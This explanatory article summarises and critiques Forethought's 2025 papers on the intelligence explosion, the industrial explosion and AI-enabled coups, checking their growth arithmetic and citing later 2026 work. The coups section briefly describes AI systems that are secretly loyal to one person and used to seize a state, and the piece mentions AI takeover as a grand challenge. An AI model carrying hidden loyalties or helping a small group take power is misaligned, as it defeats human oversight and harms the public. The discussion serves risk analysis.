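# Forethought's 2025 papers on AI researcher copies, the industrial explosion and AI-enabled coups

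## Forethought, its three papers and the ideas they start from

Forethought is a small research nonprofit in Oxford, England. It studies what might happen if AI systems come to outperform people at most intellectual work, and what governments and companies could do beforehand. In spring 2025 its researchers published three papers. They cover the pace of science and technology once AI can do the work of human researchers, the growth of industry once robots can build robots, and the risk that a handful of people could use an AI workforce to take over a state. All three rely on the fact that a developer can copy a finished AI system at once, while a human expert takes decades to raise and educate.

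### The organisation

Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded Forethought in 2024. MacAskill, a philosopher, had earlier founded the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, a separate organisation that operated from 2018 to 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* entry. Forethought has fourteen staff and is funded by private donors, according to its *About us* page. Its stated mission is to research "how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems", meaning systems far more capable than any person. Staff aim to publish without regard to the Overton window, the range of ideas considered respectable at a given time, and they share results with AI companies, think tanks and policy-makers. In a pitch to donors, *Research on how to navigate the transition*, Forethought says its research has contributed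 to AI companies' plans.

The authors are fairly closely connected. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that now operates as Coefficient Giving, and at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Lawfare's *Tom Davidson* profile. Rose Hadshar did contract research for Open Philanthropy and before that managed projects at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, according to Forethought's *Rose Hadshar* page. Fin Moorhouse also worked at that institute, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse* biography. Agreement among the three papers is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because their authors share colleagues, assumptions and in several cases earlier drafts of the same ideas.

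### The three works

MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on 11 March 2025 and posted it as a 61-page preprint in June. They argue that the combined thinking power of AI systems is growing so much faster than the human research workforce that, soon after AI catches up, a century's worth of technological progress could happen within ten years. Societies would then have to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should start preparing now because they cannot leave all of those decisions to future AI.

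The authors think a century of progress in a decade, or far more, is "more likely than not", even allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. This assumes that developers keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. They are a little more confident that AI will match the best human researchers within a decade or two, which they call "fairly likely".

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a full report with recommendations for companies and governments, followed on 15 April. Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but sufficiently advanced AI could do all their work. A very small group, or one person, could then take power even in an established democracy, using AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, secretly loyal to someone, or so capable that sole access to them is enough.

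The coups report describes the risk of extreme harm as "significant" if nobody intervenes, but gives no probability. It says countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels. The whole report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It acknowledges broad disagreement about when or whether such AI will exist, but treats it as probable enough to plan for.

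The last of the three, *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), dated 21 May, is much more tentative. Davidson and Hadshar call it "a rough research note" and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They argue that once robots and automated factories can produce more of both without human labour, physical production could grow at an accelerating rate, eventually doubling in days or weeks. This would begin later than the rapid improvement of AI itself and go more slowly, partly because building factories takes longer than copying software.

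The March paper provides the framework for the other two. It contains short passages on self-expanding industry and the concentration of power, which the later papers develop at length. All three assume that AI will be able to stand in for large numbers of skilled people, so an error in that assumption would weaken all of them.

### Models, copies and compute

An AI model of the kind these papers discuss is a file containing a very large set of numbers, which determine how a computer turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, computers work through huge quantities of text and practice problems and adjust the numbers until the outputs improve. For the largest models, this takes months on a vast array of specialised chips. Running the model, or inference, means applying the finished numbers to a new task, and a single run needs only a tiny fraction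 of the hardware that training required. "Compute" means the computing power used for training or inference, and is usually measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation.

Developers pay to train a model once, and each additional copy then costs only the hardware to run it on. The number of copies is roughly the compute available for running models divided by the compute each copy needs. People can't be copied this way, so a hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its best one has to find somebody who began training many years ago. Davidson and Hadshar point out that robots can't be copied this way either. Millions of copies of a powerful new AI system could run as soon as training ends, but the millionth perfect humanoid robot would come years after the first.

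Copies can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as a full-time employee, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use that factor of five to estimate the size of a future AI workforce. But a million copies would not necessarily produce as much as a million researchers, since identical copies may duplicate each other's work and share the same blind spots. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore define what they call AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much as all running AI systems together.

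Algorithms improve as well as hardware, letting a developer reach the same result with less arithmetic. "Effective compute" combines the two. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines it as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. For example, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms might achieve as much as ten with 2020 algorithms. A developer with twice the chips and algorithms twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to a million times the effective compute it had used for GPT-2 about four years earlier. GPT-2 produced grammatical text with almost no meaning, while GPT-4 was a useful general assistant.

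### Growth rates and doubling times

Much of the argument in all three papers is about growth, and growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3% a year, roughly the pace of the world economy since 1900, doubling takes 23 years. At 30% it takes 2.6 years. Because growth compounds, ten years at 30% multiply output about 14 times, not far short of the 19-fold increase from a century at 3%.

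Steady growth of this kind has a constant doubling time, however high the rate. The sense of "explosion" that matters most for the industrial argument is growth with shrinking doubling times. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would then take just under two years, instead of the ten years needed if every doubling took a year. No physical process can continue like that indefinitely. People disagree about whether doubling times would shrink at all, and how many doublings would happen before something ran out.

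Forethought uses the word "explosion" for growth in three different quantities. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in the total cognitive capability of AI systems. A technology explosion is a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress, and an industrial explosion is a rapid, self-feeding expansion of physical production. One could happen without the others, at least for a while. For example, many technologies would not advance if highly capable AI had no laboratories to direct.

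### Where the ideas come from

The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician Irving John Good (excerpted on the website organism.earth). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

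The logic is neat, but it doesn't specify how fast the process would go. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the process could stop after a few rounds or take centuries. Davidson spent several years at Open Philanthropy trying to estimate the speed.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether the world economy might one day grow by 30% a year, ten times its recent pace. The report's case rests largely on economic history. Ten thousand years ago the economy took about 3,000 years to double. Growth then sped up because ideas such as better farming supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop broke around 1880, when families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, and growth at the economic frontier has been roughly constant since. AI that could generate ideas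 as well as people do would restore the loop, because the proceeds of new ideas can buy more computers and so more AI systems.

Davidson put at least a 10% probability on this happening by 2100. He estimated a better than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time, and a better than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. Data from before the modern era are very uncertain, and many economists explain the historical acceleration by a one-off change around the industrial revolution, which gives less reason to expect a repeat. Davidson also conceded that any essential task that still needed a human could hold back the whole process, and this has become the main point of disagreement in later debates.

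Davidson's 2023 study covered a narrower question, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value) and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson guessed that crossing this gap would take about 10,000 times more effective compute, with anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible, and then simulated how long it would take. With human investment alone, the best-guess inputs gave about twelve years. When AI took over part of the work of improving chips and algorithms in the simulation, the same inputs gave about five. Running the simulation many times over the range of uncertain inputs gave a median of roughly three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than ten months and a one-in-ten chance of more than twelve years. The drop from twelve years to five is an estimate of the effect of Good's loop, but the model leaves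 out training data as an input and ignores delays in putting new systems to use.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a more vivid version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. The hardware used to train it could run millions of instances, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei did not think such a country would transform the world overnight, because cells grow at their own pace, particle physicists lack data more than cleverness, and clinical trials have legal requirements. But he found it equally implausible that the extra intelligence would add very little. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was writing of 50 million such minds and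 thought powerful AI might be only one to two years away. His forecast deserves some discount because the head of a company that sells AI has reasons to talk up its prospects.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar borrow Amodei's phrase in the coups report. Their worry is about who would give the country its orders.

### More than alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against a view they consider common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. On this view, AI systems will permanently disempower humanity if alignment fails, but if it succeeds, people will use aligned AI to solve whatever problems remain.

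MacAskill and Moorhouse do not dispute the first half, and they regard the risk of an AI takeover as substantial and still too neglected. They object to the second half, mostly because of timing. They argue that some dangers will arrive before there is any aligned superintelligence to help with them, and that some remedies work only in advance. Their best example is an agreement to share power. Rivals have a reason to sign one while they do not know which of them will come out ahead, but not after one of them has won. The coups report contains a blunter objection. AI that does exactly what its controller wants is aligned to that controller, so if the controller wants to overthrow the government, successful alignment makes the coup easier.

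MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled would significantly affect the value of present and future life. Their list includes AI taking over, the humans who control AI seizing power, new weapons of mass destruction, and one group's values becoming entrenched for a very long time. It also includes the rights of digital minds, claims to resources in space, competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, damage to public reasoning, and the risk of missing out on enormous shared wealth.

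A defender of the all-or-nothing view could answer that aligned AI advisers would help people handle every item on that list. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the advisers might help a great deal, but point out that people would still have to take in the advice and act on it, and that human brains and parliamentary calendars don't speed up along with technology. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In an alternative version, the century keeps its normal length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

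## AI researcher copies and a century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse defend four premises that together imply a compressed century. The first is that the number of AI copies developers could run grows about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows about 4%. The second is that AI research effort will probably match human research effort within two decades, and the third is that it will keep growing quickly for at least ten years after that. The fourth is that more research effort brings faster technological progress. This last premise is the weakest, because technological progress depends on laboratories, factories and customers as well as on computers.

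### How fast the copies multiply

In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (short pieces of text, often single words) from its model GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a model that scored better on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, cost about $0.04 for the same amount. That is a 500-fold drop in price, or roughly tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. If developers used both gains to run more copies of equally capable models, the number of copies could grow 25-fold a year.

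The tenfold figure is the less certain of the two, partly because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue for it on the grounds that doubling effective training compute, which also grows more than tenfold a year, roughly halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability. A study of AI playing a board game fits that ratio. But they note in a footnote that research on language models suggests halving the running cost requires quadrupling effective training compute. Costs would then fall only about threefold a year and copies would multiply about eightfold, still far faster than human research has ever grown.

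They think 25-fold is an underestimate, because developers could run fewer but smarter systems, and the best human researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Having more people does not always make up for lower ability. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "world" team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves suggested by four strong players.

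The same point also counts against the estimate. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research consists of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology makes AI labour cheaper and also shrinks the human-only share. If it only made AI labour cheaper, extra copies would be held up by the tasks that still needed a person. A 25-fold rise in copies is therefore a 25-fold rise in AI research effort only if the copies can do nearly all of the work.

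MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that AI research effort is growing "600 times faster" than human research effort. This is the ratio of their annual growth rates, which are 2,400% (a 25-fold increase) and 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of about 80, since AI research effort doubles every 79 days and the number of human researchers doubles every 17.7 years.

Forethought's claim that total research effort would still grow much faster than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100 depends on how the slowdown is measured. Dividing the annual growth rate of 2,400% by 100 leaves 24%, which supports the claim. But if the doubling time became 100 times longer, AI research effort would double about every 21 years, more slowly than the human workforce.

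### Parity and the decade after it

AI research effort reaches parity with human effort when AI contributes as much as a second human research workforce would. In 2025, the case for expecting this within two decades rested mainly on test scores and trends. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, and 18 months later the best models outscored experts. The length of the machine-learning tasks that AI could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated that trend "naively", as they put it, and estimated that AI could complete many month-long tasks within three to six years. They acknowledged that such tests have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas researchers must choose what to work on and often wait days for a result.

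Forethought's illustration starts with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers. Their number would have to grow a hundredfold to match the world's roughly 10 million human researchers. That would take about 1.4 years at 25-fold annual growth, or about 2.9 years at fivefold growth. Matching all 8 billion living people would take 3.5 or 7 years, respectively.

Those two growth rates come from their scenarios for the decade after parity:

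| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for training | no growth | 2x a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x a year | 5x a year |
| Compute for running models | 2x a year | 2.5x a year |
| AI research effort | 5x a year | 25x a year |
| Total growth over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The text accompanying this table puts the lower figure at "ten billion-fold", but multiplying the rows gives ten million. "Billion" is probably a slip, and it overstates the conservative case a thousandfold.

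The conservative case is also less cautious than its name suggests, because it assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year for a decade after training runs have stopped growing. Elsewhere MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that each tenfold increase in training compute brings about a 5.4-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Under that rule algorithms would stop improving too, and growth in hardware for running models would raise AI research effort only 1,000-fold. The rule may be too strict if millions of AI researchers are working on better algorithms. Still, the version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on Forethought's website adds a warning that the returns to scaling up the initial stage of training seem to be falling faster than before.

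### From research effort to technology

To turn effort into technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = c · R^p · A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. If p is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of discovery. If b is above zero, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse set p at 0.75 and b at 2.4, following estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for 1930 to 2015. With these values, technology improves by 1.25% a year when research effort grows by 4% a year.

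The equation can be used to work out how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into ten years. Rearranging it and adding up over time shows that progress in any period depends on the starting level of technology and the sum of R^p over that period. If a fast decade and a normal century start and finish at the same levels of technology, those sums must be equal, and b drops out because ideas get harder to find by the same amount in both cases.

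If p = 1 and the starting workforce counts as 1, a century of 4% growth adds up to (1.04^100 − 1) / ln 1.04, or about 1,260 workforce-years. To supply the same total in a decade, effort must grow about 850-fold, nearly doubling every year. A tenfold increase would fall far short, partly because the normal century ends with 50 times as many researchers as it began with.

| p | Growth in effort needed over ten years | Growth per year |
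|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850x | 2.0x |
| 0.75 | 2,600x | 2.2x |
| 0.5 | 25,000x | 2.8x |
| 0.25 | 30 million x | 5.6x |

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a lower requirement, "600 or more", although they use p = 0.75. They assume that effort jumps 21.5-fold overnight, enough to make progress ten times faster immediately, and then grows 40% a year. Without the initial jump, the requirement is 2,600.

The correction barely affects their conclusion. Ten-million-fold growth is almost 4,000 times what p = 0.75 requires, and is enough for any p above about 0.27. They cite evidence that p is higher than 0.5, and an argument that some of the apparent duplication arises because the most able people become researchers first, an effect that would not apply to copies of one AI system. But identical copies might duplicate each other's work more than people do, and nobody has measured p for a workforce millions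 of times larger than today's.

For the conservative case, the equation gives about 280 years of progress in the decade, slightly below the paper's "over three hundred". Even the 1,000-fold growth from hardware alone would give about 80 years.

### Laboratories and experiments

The calculation so far counts only the thinking in research. But chemists also need reactors, drug developers need patients, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these constraints will slow progress. In a footnote, they give thinking a weight of 0.7 in research effort and physical labour and equipment a weight of 0.3, based on how American research budgets divide between wages and other costs. If the physical part never grew, thinking would have to increase about 74,000-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade at p = 0.75. That exceeds the 10,000-fold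 increase they allow for in the text, but ten-million-fold growth would be more than enough.

The formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution. The formula sets it at 1, which lets output rise without limit while equipment stays fixed. Below 1, output has a ceiling. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite thinking would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold, and progress would be about 2.5 times faster. The ceiling on research effort is about 120-fold at 0.8 and about 50,000-fold at 0.9. The case for a century in a decade therefore depends on this elasticity, which the conservative scenario does not include, and modest changes in it decide the outcome.

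Another of their footnotes, prompted by the economist Phil Trammell, shows the same problem in a different way. If AI researchers take on the easily divided tasks first, so that each further multiplication of effort adds a fixed amount to the rate of progress, ten million-fold growth in effort makes progress about 13 times faster by the end of the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the conservative case then "no longer seems clear". The average speed-up over the decade is only about sevenfold, or 70 years of progress, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

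Their main reply is that overall progress is an average across fields. Medicine and particle physics could stall while mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology advanced rapidly. Abundant AI labour could also reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on how best to use a scarce machine. People could move from desk research into running experiments, and robots could later take over much of that work.

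These replies make a large acceleration plausible, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note a weakness in the appeal to averages. When one industry becomes much more productive, its share of the economy can shrink, as happened to farming, so a thousand years' progress in mathematics might add little to the measured total. The stronger reply is that experiments could be better designed. Researchers today often choose them with little analysis because their time is expensive.

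### Whether AI can improve itself without more hardware

AI research has its own physical bottleneck, computing power for experiments. The software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI improves it further, would have to run on a fixed stock of chips. Many inventions speed up their own development slightly without starting an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier, which saved time for the engineers designing the next one, though the feedback died out almost at once. For a loop to accelerate, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think studies of past software progress suggest that it does, and they put the odds of an accelerating loop at about even.

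In the notation above, the condition is that p exceeds b for AI software. It fails for technology as a whole, where p is estimated at 0.75 and b at 2.4, so the argument holds only if research is unusually productive in software. AI software certainly has room to improve. By one very rough estimate, training a language model takes 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses while growing up.

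Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed that this condition is enough only if researchers can substitute for computing power with an elasticity above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, hardware caps useful research effort, and progress explodes only if each discovery makes the next one easier. If discoveries did get easier in this way, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

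Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If firms respond by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible.

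But a firm may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as its best one, and those models have grown so quickly that each test has become more expensive relative to wages. When large experiments were counted instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

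The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which particularly undermines the pessimistic estimate. Computing power for experiments is also only one of several constraints. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds shortages of human labour, training compute and data, any of which could weaken the loop.

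The conservative scenario reaches a century of progress in a decade without the loop. The loop matters more for how suddenly the change would come and whether one AI project could pull far ahead of its rivals.

### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected mathematics and computer science to speed up most, since neither needs a laboratory. They were right about mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. It estimates the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, which is less than many mathematicians earn in a day or two. In November an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models.

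In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and sees no precedent for this in the history of science. But solved problems are an imperfect measure of a whole field, and these results don't establish that mathematics overall is moving ten times faster, the pace needed for a century of progress in a decade.

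Individual mathematicians may notice a much smaller change. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a personal productivity gain of about 50%, although AI often does hours of work in minutes. With that gain, a job still takes two-thirds as long as before, and most of that time goes to steps that AI does badly or to understanding the result.

AI research has also sped up, at least at one company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research its model Claude performs. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work was fully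 autonomous. Anthropic used Claude models to grade about 15,000 tasks from internal records, so the estimate relies on Claude's assessment of its own contribution.

Limited outside evidence supports the same conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Eliminating 26% of the work would speed up development by only about 35%, so AI help with other tasks, extra hardware or extra staff must account for some of the doubling.

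On the same day, the research nonprofit METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that their catastrophic risks were low.

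### From discoveries to use

Technology in the growth equation means productivity across the economy, so a discovery counts only once people use it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results. He expected some to follow once mathematicians had understood the ideas, or once people let AI understand and apply them too.

Even in software, which needs no factories, human review could limit how much reaches users. Suppose AI tripled the code that a company's programmers wrote, but releases rose by only 30% because people still had to check and ship each one. This would imply a p of about 0.24, too low for the conservative scenario to produce a century of progress in a decade. If AI could also check and ship the releases, p would be higher.

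MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the worry about slow adoption by pointing out that a fixed lag of a few years would delay the decade of rapid progress but not prevent it. But the lag could grow with a tenfold increase in inventions, because each new drug, machine or building method competes for the attention of the same regulators, managers and customers. AI could shorten the lag by doing the testing and paperwork, if institutions allow it to.

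## The industrial explosion: robots and factories that build more of themselves

Even a vast AI workforce would have to wait for laboratories, factories and power stations that people take years to build. An industrial explosion would shorten the wait, because robots would do the building. A company that doubles its machines today must also find people to run them, and the supply of people grows slowly. If robots did this work, each round of construction would add both equipment and workers for the next.

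Davidson and Hadshar picture a set of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the set as a whole can reproduce itself. No single robot would have to copy itself. Many early robots may be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later ones could take whatever shape does the job best.

### Why it would start later and go more slowly

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over intellectual work before physical work. Office work produces documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from, whereas data on lifting, fitting and welding is expensive to collect. AI research also covers a narrower range of tasks than the physical economy, and nearly all of it happens on computers.

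Davidson and Hadshar also expect slower growth, partly because robots can't be copied like software and partly because robot technology improves more slowly. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that robots take one to four years to become twice as cost-effective.

However, some existing hardware could do more with better software. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note pointed out that if human-level AI existed today, Tesla's cars could all drive themselves, because the company already has the cars but lacks the AI. Parts of the physical economy might therefore change sooner than the general argument implies.

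### Three stages

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could advise them in real time, while other systems reorganised whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-time gain of about tenfold. They attribute a factor of two to more productive workers, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better-run organisations contribute a factor of three, which is roughly how much more productive top firms are than average ones. Office workers moving into manual jobs contribute another factor of two.

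The last factor is doubtful. Another reader of the note observed that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many people who lost desk jobs might prefer to live on benefits. People who moved into manual work would also need tools and materials. Without that factor, the gain is sixfold, which still equals about 60 years of economic growth at 3% a year.

Human bodies can only work so efficiently, so further growth would depend on robots. In the second stage, robots gradually take over the remaining physical tasks, including making more robots, which completes the feedback loop. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to be faster because small things are quicker to build, just as bacteria reproduce much faster than large animals. Davidson later accepted that AI might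 skip the robot stage and go straight to nanotechnology or engineered organisms.

### How long the first doubling would take

A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of factory equipment a year could double itself in a year. Davidson and Hadshar apply this reasoning to American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. They write "billion" for both amounts, which must be a mistake. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), by Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, puts all private productive capital in the United States at about $27 trillion.

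Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. A table in Davidson and Hadshar's appendix inverts this division, but their text has it right. The calculation leaves out human labour, which makes up about half of production costs, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this. They then assume that very capable AI managers would make the process two to four times faster, which shortens the doubling time to between six months and a year.

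"The Industrial Explosion" also estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But a robot's price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the robot population had to double in two years, new factories would have only two years to pay for themselves, and each robot's share would be five times larger. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate to one to two years. That range holds up, since the break-even time is 1.1 years if the factory accounts for a fifth of the robot's price and only 2.0 years if it accounts for all of it. Cheap AI engineers and managers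 might then halve the cost, bringing the final estimate to a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar give inconsistent estimates of how quickly the number of robots would double. They write in the main text that it would initially take about a year, but conclude in the appendix that "a few years" is likely. The appendix mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

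The longer figure is safer, because both calculations assume that every machine is used to make more machines. People now consume about 80% of what the economy produces. Davidson told a critic that doublings would take five times as long if that continued.

### A more detailed estimate

Binder replaces the single ratio for manufacturing with government tables of what 398 American industries buy from one another and what equipment they use. The tables capture how industries depend on one another. For example, extra machine tools are little help without enough steel or electricity. Binder calculates how fast all the industries could expand together if robots did the work, technology stayed the same and the economy reinvested everything.

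Allowing for construction delays, poorer ores and costlier energy, output would double every 1.2 years if factories produced as much as they could in an emergency, and every nine months if they ran nonstop. With plausible levels of consumption, these doubling times would rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

These figures are for an economy already organized for growth, with far more heavy industry than today's. Starting from the current economy, total production would take several years to double and electricity generation about four years, as Binder explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

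Binder's method is more careful than Davidson and Hadshar's, but it is not an independent check, because he helped suggest the manufacturing calculation to them and Davidson commented on his work. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the EA Forum thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed "very little about its likelihood", which seems right. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder replies that they are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, but concedes that they may be right.

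### Why the doublings might get shorter

If technology didn't change, the number of robots would double at a steady pace. But manufacturers usually cut costs as they make more of a product, a pattern known as an experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar reason that halving the cost of making robots would halve the doubling time, because the same resources would produce robots twice as fast.

"The Industrial Explosion" uses data from other sectors because it lacks good data on robots. Costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries, after about three in the economy as a whole, and after as many as ten in some chemical, energy and farming sectors. The paper assumes that robot costs halve after one to five doublings.

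Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 1.5 years and the three after that take nine months. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow, so the number of robots would become infinite by then if nothing stopped the growth.

Davidson and Hadshar think energy would limit the number of robots. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If 5% of that powered robots using 100 watts each, about as much as a human body uses, it would support 10^14 robots, or about 12,000 for every living person. When they wrote, manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids, which left room for a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings.

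| Doublings in number needed to halve the cost | Doubling time at the energy limit | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 2 years |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6 years |
| 5 | 6 days | 10 years |
| 10 | 46 days | 18 years |

A robot population that doubles in 0.03 seconds is absurd, so at least the steepest curve must stop holding well before the energy limit. The last row is outside Davidson and Hadshar's range for robots but within the range for the sectors they looked at. Every time in the table also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it took three years, the six-year case would take 18.

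A bigger problem with starting from 100,000 humanoids is that mines, factories and power lines would have to multiply as well, and the world already has a great many of them. In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that world energy use could rise only 1,000 to 10,000-fold. If industry as a whole grew by that much and its costs halved with every three doublings, its doubling time would fall from a year to between two and a half and five weeks. With five doublings per halving, it would fall to two or three months. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but industry would not double in hours. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they left out other types of equipment, and that any type with a less favourable curve could hold back the rest.

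They also compare robots with animals. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day, and rats in six weeks. This is evidence that physical things with brains can reproduce that quickly, but not that machines able to make turbines and computer chips could. Flies also eat ready-made food, whereas an industry has to produce its own inputs. Another reader of the note suggested duckweed, a plant that can double in a day or two using sunlight. It is a better comparison in that respect, but it produces only more duckweed, not the range of things an industry has to make.

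Davidson and Hadshar originally called days or weeks an "upper bound" on speed. A reader asked why evolution should have produced the fastest possible design, and Davidson agreed that the term was wrong. He now thinks the estimate could be too high or too low.

### Minerals, power and chips

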